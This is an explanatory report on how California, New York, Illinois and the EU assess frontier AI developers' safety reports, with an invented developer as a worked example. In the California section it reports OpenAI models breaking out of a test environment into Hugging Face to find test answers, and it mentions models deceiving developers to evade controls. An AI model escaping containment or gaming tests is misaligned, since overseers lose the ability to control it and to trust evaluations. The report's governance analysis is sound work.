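# Who judges whether a frontier AI developer's safety report is adequate, and what scientific consensus can settle

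## What is a frontier safety report, and in what ways can it be inadequate?

In a frontier safety report, the developer of a highly capable AI model describes the severe dangers it looked for, the tests it ran, what it found and the safeguards it added. These dangers include help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks and the developer losing control of the model. Companies also call these reports system cards, model cards or risk reports. Until recently, companies wrote them voluntarily. California now requires them, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and in the European Union developers file a fuller version, the Model Report, with a regulator.

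A developer writes the safety report about its own product, and someone else then has to judge it. People who call a report inadequate may be objecting to anything from an empty section to a danger they think nobody should accept, and these objections need different evidence and different judges.

### The documents and their readers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the laws draw the line by computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, later fine-tuning included. It puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The same two numbers appear in the Illinois General Assembly's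 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and in the amended New York act as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it. (New York's governor signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.)

The EU sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Its detailed expectations are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

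A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks across all its frontier models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are abilities at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The developer writes the framework and, under the state acts, publishes it on its website. In the EU, it also gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

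A safety report, by contrast, usually covers a single model. SB 53 requires the developer to publish it no later than the model's release, though the developer may redact trade secrets and security-related information. A system card that contains the required information is enough. The EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office instead, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and must contain "a detailed justification" for why the model's risks are acceptable.

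That last requirement comes close to a safety case, a format that the nuclear power and aviation industries used long before AI companies took an interest in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The developer writes the case, ideally an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Test results alone do not qualify, because the developer also has to explain why they are relevant and sufficient. Under the paper's approach, the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

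### An invented report

The company and all figures in this example are invented. A developer named Larkfield is about to release a model. In its safety report, Larkfield concludes from three tests that the model gives novices no significant help towards a biological weapon.

- A question benchmark. The model answers 58% of 200 multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology correctly. Biologists with doctorates average 65%, and Larkfield treats anything below the expert average as reassuring.
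- An expert red-team exercise, in which specialists try to draw dangerous output from the model. Eight microbiologists spend a week each on it and report that the answers contain errors which a novice would not notice.
- A trial with 24 people who have no training in biology. Half of them use the model and the internet, half the internet alone, and all write a plan for a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Graders pass four of the twelve plans from the model group and two of the twelve from the other. The difference is not statistically significant.

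The design follows real practice. METR describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet using methods including a public biology benchmark and uplift trials, which measure how much more people can do with the model than with other available tools. The EU Code lists question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable methods.

### Five ways to fail

| Fault | What would reveal it | Kind of judgement |
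|---|---|---|
| Required content is missing | A checklist | Clerical |
| The developer broke its own framework | Internal records, such as test logs | Factual |
| A statement is false or misleading | Internal records, read against the published words | Factual, with a legal question about what was reasonable |
| The evidence does not support the conclusion | Expert analysis of the tests | Scientific |
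| The evidence supports the conclusion, but the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) is too high | A comparison of the estimated risk with a limit that someone has chosen | Political, resting on a scientific estimate |

Missing content is the easiest fault to find. Under SB 53, a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. If Larkfield's report left out the outside evaluators, anyone checking it against this list would notice. Some omissions are harder to find. The EU Code also requires a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes how to find what a company has left out of its specification by comparing it with the company's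 advertising, framework and Model Report. A behaviour that the company advertises but does not specify is a likely omission.

A completeness check of this sort cannot separate a good trial from a poor one. Larkfield's report would pass whether the trial had 24 participants or three. Only an adequacy review addresses whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Completeness requirements can still provide material for that review. The EU Code, for instance, requires developers to describe how they ran and scored each relevant test and to attach at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. A clerk can count the samples, and a specialist can then read them to judge the test.

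Now suppose that Larkfield promised in its framework to run every human trial on a version of the model without refusal training, so that the trial would measure the model's full ability. The logs show that participants used the ordinary version, which declined many of their questions. Larkfield has broken its framework, and nobody could have learned this from the published report. Under SB 53, this breach is itself a violation, whatever the model's real risk.

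Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit every year. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements, along with any "material deviations". The audit checks compliance, and a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. The EU Code therefore requires a developer's periodic review of its framework to cover both adequacy (whether the measures are appropriate for the risks) and adherence (whether the developer followed them). Buhl and colleagues likewise say that a developer's safety case must justify the framework as well as show that the developer followed it.

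How easily an auditor can establish a breach depends on how the company worded its promise. If the company promised to use a particular version of the model, the auditor can check its records. But the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, which Anthropic has since rewritten, set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. Whether a model has crossed a threshold like that is a scientific question that an auditor can't answer just by checking records.

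The same shortcut in the trial could produce a false statement. If Larkfield writes in its report that the participants used "the model without safeguards", that statement would be inconsistent with the logs, and the difference is large enough to matter to a reader. SB 53 exempts such a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected. The exemption was added late, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

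Larkfield's headline claim of "no significant help" is harder to deal with. It is also a statement about catastrophic risk, and it may turn out to be wrong. To decide whether it was still reasonable, a court would probably want to know what a competent evaluator would have concluded from the same tests, so a dispute about honesty can turn into a dispute about science.

### Where expert agreement counts

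Even if Larkfield did everything it promised and described it all truthfully, the evidence may still not support the conclusion. The numbers in the trial show how.

The model group had a success rate of 33% and the other group 17%, a difference of 17 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 17 points lower with the model to 51 points higher. The result is equally compatible with a model that gives no help and one that raises novices' success rate from one in six to two in three. Larkfield had twelve people in each group, but would have needed about 100 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from one in six to one in three.

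The other two tests do not support the conclusion either. A model that scores below experts on a benchmark may still know far more than a novice, and the claim is about novices. The red-teamers' point about unnoticed errors is a plausible prediction about how beginners would fare, but only the trial tested it, and the trial was too small to confirm or refute it.

Scientific consensus, meaning broad agreement among qualified researchers on a specific claim, matters most here. Counting samples or reading a log doesn't require it. Hardly any statistician would accept a non-significant result from Larkfield's trial of 24 people as proof of no effect. But specialists could reasonably differ on whether a good written plan predicts success at a laboratory bench. Experts might therefore agree that Larkfield has not shown its model to be safe while disagreeing about whether it is dangerous. Their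 agreement is enough to find the report inadequate if the reviewer starts from the assumption Buhl and colleagues recommend.

Better science would not remove the last fault in the table. Suppose Larkfield repeats the trial with enough people and a realistic laboratory task, and every reviewer accepts the finding that the model gives novices a small but real advantage. Larkfield corrects its conclusion and adds safeguards that stop most but not all misuse. The report is now complete, honest and well supported, but anyone could still object that the remaining risk is too high.

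To settle that objection, someone has to choose a limit. Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Scientists could try to estimate whether a model reaches that limit. Biology and statistics can't determine whether the limit should be one in ten million or one in a hundred thousand, because that depends on what the model is worth to people and on who bears the danger.

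SB 53 defines the size of a catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident) but does not set a maximum acceptable probability for it. Under the EU Code, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify and which must include a safety margin. It may proceed only if the model meets those criteria. A New York bill of May 2026 would give the state part of this choice. According to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), a state office would set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill was in committee at that point.

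### The legal words behind "gaping holes"

A critic who finds "gaping holes" in a safety report could mean any of the five faults. The phrase has no legal force. The state acts and the EU Code between them use four expressions for such faults, each with a narrower meaning.

- "Materially false or misleading": all three state acts forbid such statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks.
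- "Adequate": in the state acts "adequacy of mitigations" is something the developer reviews for itself, in a process that its framework must describe; in the EU Code a framework is adequate if its measures are appropriate for the risks.
- "State of the art": the EU Code sets this as the minimum for frameworks, model tests and risk modelling, a standard that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places far beyond current industry practice; the state acts call only for an account of how the developer incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices".
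- "Reasonable": in the state acts this is half of the defence for a false statement, with good faith as the other half; in the EU Code, "reasonable grounds to believe" that events have materially undermined the case for a model oblige the developer to update its report.

No wording in the state acts clearly covers a report that is complete, truthful in its details and faithful to its framework, but relies on a trial of 24 people. To act on such a report, an attorney general would have to argue that drawing so firm a conclusion from so little evidence was itself misleading.

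## What can California, New York and Illinois decide about a safety report?

None of the three state acts sets up an official review of whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Officials can penalise weak science only by presenting it as a missing document, a misleading statement or a breach of the developer's own framework.

The states differ mainly in who checks on developers. California relies on its Attorney General and, in practice, on employees and outside critics who notice something wrong. New York is creating an office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors. In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires AI companies to use one.

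### What California receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to disclose some material to the public and some to a state office. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish their risk summaries and a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

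The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. One of the ten subjects is the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the act does not separately require developers to use them. A developer could arguably comply by explaining that it relies on its own staff.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives material that the public does not see. A large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

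The office has to review the incident reports, but the act doesn't require it to review the risk summaries and gives no procedure for sending one back as unconvincing. Outsiders can't easily review the summaries either, because they are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. A break-in that injured nobody would have to qualify in some other way, for instance because a model deceived its developer to get around its controls. Even that deception would not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

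The act gives scientific literature a formal role only in the review of which companies the law should cover. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It must consider the views of academics, among others. California has no procedure for asking scientists whether a company's tests were any good.

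### What the Attorney General can sue over

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. A large developer is liable only if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

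The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a basic report and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the act itself sets no fine for breaking either rule. The clause also doesn't provide for orders to withdraw a report, repeat a test or delay a release.

The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false and misleading statements. It doesn't excuse a company that breaks its framework or omits a required summary, even through an honest oversight. The act doesn't specify which side has to prove that a mistaken statement was reasonable.

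Suppose an official in the Attorney General's office thinks the 24-person trial at Larkfield, the invented developer, was worthless. She could argue that its conclusion of "no significant help" was misleading. But that would be harder to argue if Larkfield had printed the number of participants and the confidence interval next to the conclusion, because a competent reader could then have seen how little the trial proved.

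Her other option is to look for a promise in the framework. If Larkfield had promised "statistically robust" trials, running one with twelve people in each group would arguably be a breach. A court would have to decide what "robust" means, probably after hearing rival experts. The law would then be enforcing a scientific standard, though one that Larkfield had chosen for itself. If the company had promised only to "consider relevant evidence", she would have almost no basis for claiming a breach. Companies' lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague frameworks. A developer that regrets a precise promise can also change it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

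The Attorney General would also have to find out what happened. SB 53 gives her no routine access to test logs. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, which at least preserves it for an investigation. Employees are probably the more useful source. The act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. A Larkfield engineer who knew the company had tested the wrong version of the model would be reporting a violation. If she complained only that the trial was too small, she would be protected only if she had reasonable cause to believe this was a violation or revealed such a danger.

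### Trust but verify

California's approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request and published in 2025. Its slogan was "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to carry out SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

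The text of SB 53 is much more specific about the trusting than the verifying. Officials receive documents and can punish certain faults in them, but the act provides for no state testing of models and no inspections. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also treat the required level of detail in a framework as one of the choices the state still has to make. (Several contributors have changed jobs since working on the report: one is now at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.)

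### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the company's own framework. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long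 periods, which the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The Midas Project answered that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but this general statement was not a finding against OpenAI.

Most of this dispute is about how to read a company document. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI broke the law even if the model was harmless, whereas OpenAI's own reading would mean it complied even if the model badly needed the extra safeguards. Only OpenAI's reading raises a scientific question, which is whether the model could work autonomously for long periods. Under either reading, an official who took up the complaint would not be deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe enough to release.

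### The standard in SB 1047

California nearly enacted a law that would have raised that question directly. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final version would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

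Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose this risk. The developer would have had to certify its compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. In August 2024 legislators removed the division and the perjury penalty, and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The new wording was closer to ordinary negligence law, in which a court judges the defendant's conduct and does not expect a guaranteed outcome.

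Under the final text, several parties would have judged compliance. The developer would have filed a statement of compliance with the Attorney General and hired an independent auditor every year, under auditing rules approved by a new Board of Frontier Models. In a lawsuit, the court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, using considerations listed in the bill, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

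Larkfield's 24-person trial would have been directly relevant under that list. A lawyer could have called a statistician to testify that no careful developer would rely on the trial, without showing that anyone was misled or that Larkfield had promised something better. Timing would still have been a problem, because the heaviest fines (up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, for a first violation) applied only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

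SB 53 retains a trace of this standard, but only in its introductory findings, where the legislature observes that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". The operative sections contain no duty of care.

### New York's regulator

The final version of New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows SB 53 closely. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers publish the same kinds of documents, and the ban on false statements has the same good-faith exception. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, on the same four grounds as in California. The act creates no right for private citizens to sue.

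A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A company that publishes two vague paragraphs on its capability thresholds may therefore be easier to challenge in New York. But a detailed account of a poor method would still meet New York's requirement for detail.

The larger difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act. The large developers will pay the office's costs, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with it. This resembles a licence, but the items the act lists for the statement are company names, addresses, owners and contacts. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the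 office", and the act doesn't specify how much the office could require under that phrase.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules under the act as broad, and notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department may seek a similar role in AI. Of the three states, New York seems the most likely to develop a standard for evidence without passing another law. It is uncertain whether the department's rules could allow it to reject a published report for weak science. The New York bill of May 2026 would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks, which suggests that its sponsors did not think the existing powers were enough.

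New York does not require an audit, so it has no assessor to approve, and nobody certifies a report before the developer publishes it. The main standard for a developer's conduct is its own framework, as in California.

### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a missing audit as one of the violations.

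Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body approves the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

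The auditor works to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial accounting, and checks the developer against the section of the act that contains its duties on frameworks, reports and honest statements. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results, which concern compliance with that section and not the safety of the model.

An auditor could still examine the science more closely than the act's wording suggests. The audit covers the ban on materially false or misleading statements, because the ban is in the same section. An auditor who compared Larkfield's raw results with its claim of "no significant help" could list the claim as a material deviation from the act. The auditor must explain any deviation and may recommend improvements to the company's policies and processes. The act also requires large developers to publish their summaries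 in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". But an auditor could instead confirm only that the trial took place and that the summary described it accurately. The text seems to allow either approach.

The state will know less than the auditor. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If the decisive evidence is redacted, the Attorney General has to decide whether to investigate without seeing it.

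### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that concern assessors and don't change developers' duties. Under one of them, Assembly Bill 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

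Registration involves little vetting. An auditor submits its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services and the standards it applies. The act requires auditors to assign competent staff, but it doesn't direct the agency to test the staff's competence before registering an auditor. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate complaints about auditors and remove those that break the rules.

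A registered auditor has to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available. Legislators evidently expected that some systems might lack such standards. The auditor signs a statement that the audit met the act's requirements, which is a statement about the audit rather than the model. The report must describe whether the company followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope and disclose what the auditor could not examine. If Larkfield withheld its test logs, the auditor would have to mention any material gap this left, and Larkfield could not present the audit as complete.

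Senate Bill 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the Government Operations Agency recognises as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to assess them. It is the only one of these laws under which a state vouches for someone's ability to judge risk rather than compliance. The agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028, and they must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. It will consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

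According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. The agency considers existing standards when it sets its criteria, but the act sets no scientific test that a model has to pass and defines no certificate. Companies don't have to hire any of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

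The earlier drafts would have given private assessors much more influence. The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. To be designated, a body would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", and it could have withdrawn a certificate from a model that fell short. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have relied on the body's scientific judgement and presumed that the developer had exercised reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

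Legislators then replaced this scheme with a state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of that version, the commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors, one for minimum legal compliance and an advanced one based on emerging best practices. The final act has neither the commission nor the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failure to meet such a standard does not create liability by itself.

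A California developer could therefore volunteer for an adequacy review by an organisation whose expertise the state has recognised. If that organisation found that the evidence did not support the safety report, SB 813 would not require the developer to change anything. The finding could still matter under SB 53, because a developer that received it and then repeated the report's confident conclusion in public would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

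### The laws against the five faults

| Fault | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required content is missing | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same maximum penalties as New York; annual audit checks for it from 2028 | An auditor can report it, if a developer hires one |
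| The developer broke its own framework | Same penalty, even for an honest oversight | Same penalty as for missing content | Same penalties; annual audit checks for it | A registered auditor must report it if it is within the scope of the audit |
| A statement is false or misleading | Same penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Same penalty and exception | Same penalties and exception; within the scope of the annual audit | No separate ban for developers |
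| The evidence does not support the conclusion | No direct power; the state must show a misleading statement or a broken promise | No direct power in the main duties; the regulator's rules might add one | No direct power; an auditor could raise it as a misleading statement | A designated organisation can assess it, but the developer need not hire one or act on the result |
| The residual risk is too high | No limit on acceptable risk | No limit on acceptable risk | No limit on acceptable risk | No limit on acceptable risk |

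## How would the EU AI Office judge a safety report, and what does its Scientific Panel do?

Unlike the three states, the EU has a regulator that can decide a developer's evidence is too weak and act on that judgement. The AI Office can demand the test records behind a safety report and run its own tests on the model. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can then call for new safeguards, have the model taken off the European market or fine the developer.

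The Office doesn't approve models in advance. A developer decides for itself whether to release a model and files its report around the time of release. The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can warn it about a dangerous model, but its advice doesn't bind the Commission.

### What the developer files

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, offers a model in the EU that is above the EU's computing threshold. Article 55 of the AI Act then gives Larkfield four duties. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and deliberately try to make it misbehave as part of that evaluation. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks.

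The duty to write a safety report, called a Model Report, comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice and applies only to developers that sign the Code. Article 55 doesn't mention such a report. A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and hands over an interim version first. The report must name the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for releasing the model would no longer hold. For example, Larkfield might write that its conclusion depends on the model working without specialist biology software. If users connected the model to such software, Larkfield would have to reconsider its conclusion and update the report.

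The Code is stricter about evidence than the state acts are. It distinguishes "best practice", the methods that frontier developers accept as the best, from "state of the art", the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. If every AI company ran trials with 24 people, Larkfield could claim to follow best practice, but the AI Office could still point to a larger and better trial in the literature. The Code doesn't specify which methods are state of the art, so the Office has to work that out case by case.

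Tests must also be scientifically rigorous, which the Code breaks down into internal validity (whether the result is sound under the test's conditions), external validity (whether it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Larkfield's trial falls short on internal validity because of its size, and perhaps on external validity because it tested only written plans. An official could raise both objections without accusing Larkfield of misleading anyone.

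The Code requires independent outside evaluators with the right expertise, as well as the developer, to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier reference model. It can also skip the outside test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Model Report must include the outside evaluators' reports or explain why there are none.

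For most new frontier models, the AI Office should therefore receive a second set of results to compare with the developer's. But the developer chooses the evaluator, as it chooses the auditor in Illinois.

### Developers that have not signed

Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

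A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show that it complies with the act by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a developer compare its measures with the Code's and explain how its own meet the act's requirements. It also warned that these developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

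If Larkfield had not signed the Code, the Office could not accuse it of breaking the Code's rule on outside evaluators, but it could still ask how Larkfield had met Article 55's "state of the art" requirement without them. In practice, the Office would probably start from the Code whether or not a company had signed it.

### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's page of answers for companies, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office has held them with developers since 2025 and may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient. An official who thought Larkfield's trial was too small would probably say so in a meeting, and Larkfield would either repeat the trial or defend it. Outside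 scientists might never hear about the disagreement.

If the talks failed, the Commission could take four formal steps. It doesn't have to take them in order.

| Step | Who decides | What the decision rests on | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission, sometimes at the Scientific Panel's request | A need for the information to assess compliance, or for the panel's work | Internal documents and test records |
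| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit | Insufficient information from the developer, or a systemic risk to investigate | The Office's own findings about the model |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission | For added safeguards, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | New safeguards, limits on sale, withdrawal or recall |
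| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission, after hearing the developer | An infringement that was intentional or negligent | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 91, in the Commission's online edition of the act, lets the Commission request the documents a developer has drawn up under the act and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could ask for Larkfield's test logs and learn that the participants had used the ordinary version of the model. California's Attorney General has no such routine access. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if the model is harmless.

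Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's evidence. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted less than two weeks before its powers took effect. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the company can't see which tests officials run.

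The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, including members of the Scientific Panel. When it checks an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing to the choice of expert but cannot veto it. With full access, an expert could repeat Larkfield's trial with 200 people and a version of the model that does not refuse. That would probably take months, and Larkfield could keep selling the model in the meantime unless the Commission intervened.

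Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate the model. Read literally, Article 93 doesn't let the Commission tell Larkfield to run a better trial. The Commission can request additional safeguards, but only after its own evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, so poor evidence from the developer is not enough. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the article sets no further test for such a request.

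The Commission can use these powers when a report is honest and well supported but the model it describes is still too dangerous. It could act against the remaining risk even if Larkfield had met its own criteria for acceptable risk.

In an emergency, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the act, meaning that the infringement looks likely on the evidence so far.

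Article 101 is the most direct response to weak evidence, because it lets the Commission fine a developer for breaching Article 55 itself. If Larkfield had worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission would have to find that Larkfield had acted intentionally or negligently. A company that relied on a trial it knew could not detect a doubling of novices' success would struggle to deny negligence. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider commitments the developer made under the Code.

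Before any fine, the developer can answer the Commission's preliminary findings with its own evidence. It gets at least 21 days and 50 pages, not counting annexes. It may also hire outside lawyers and technical experts to inspect the Commission's file under confidentiality terms. The right of access doesn't cover the Scientific Panel's internal documents, so Larkfield might not learn that some of the panel's experts had defended its trial. (The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.)

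### The Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the act created the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The Commission selected members for their expertise and independence from experts who applied through a public call. The regulation allows at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with one to three from each of these countries if enough qualified people apply.

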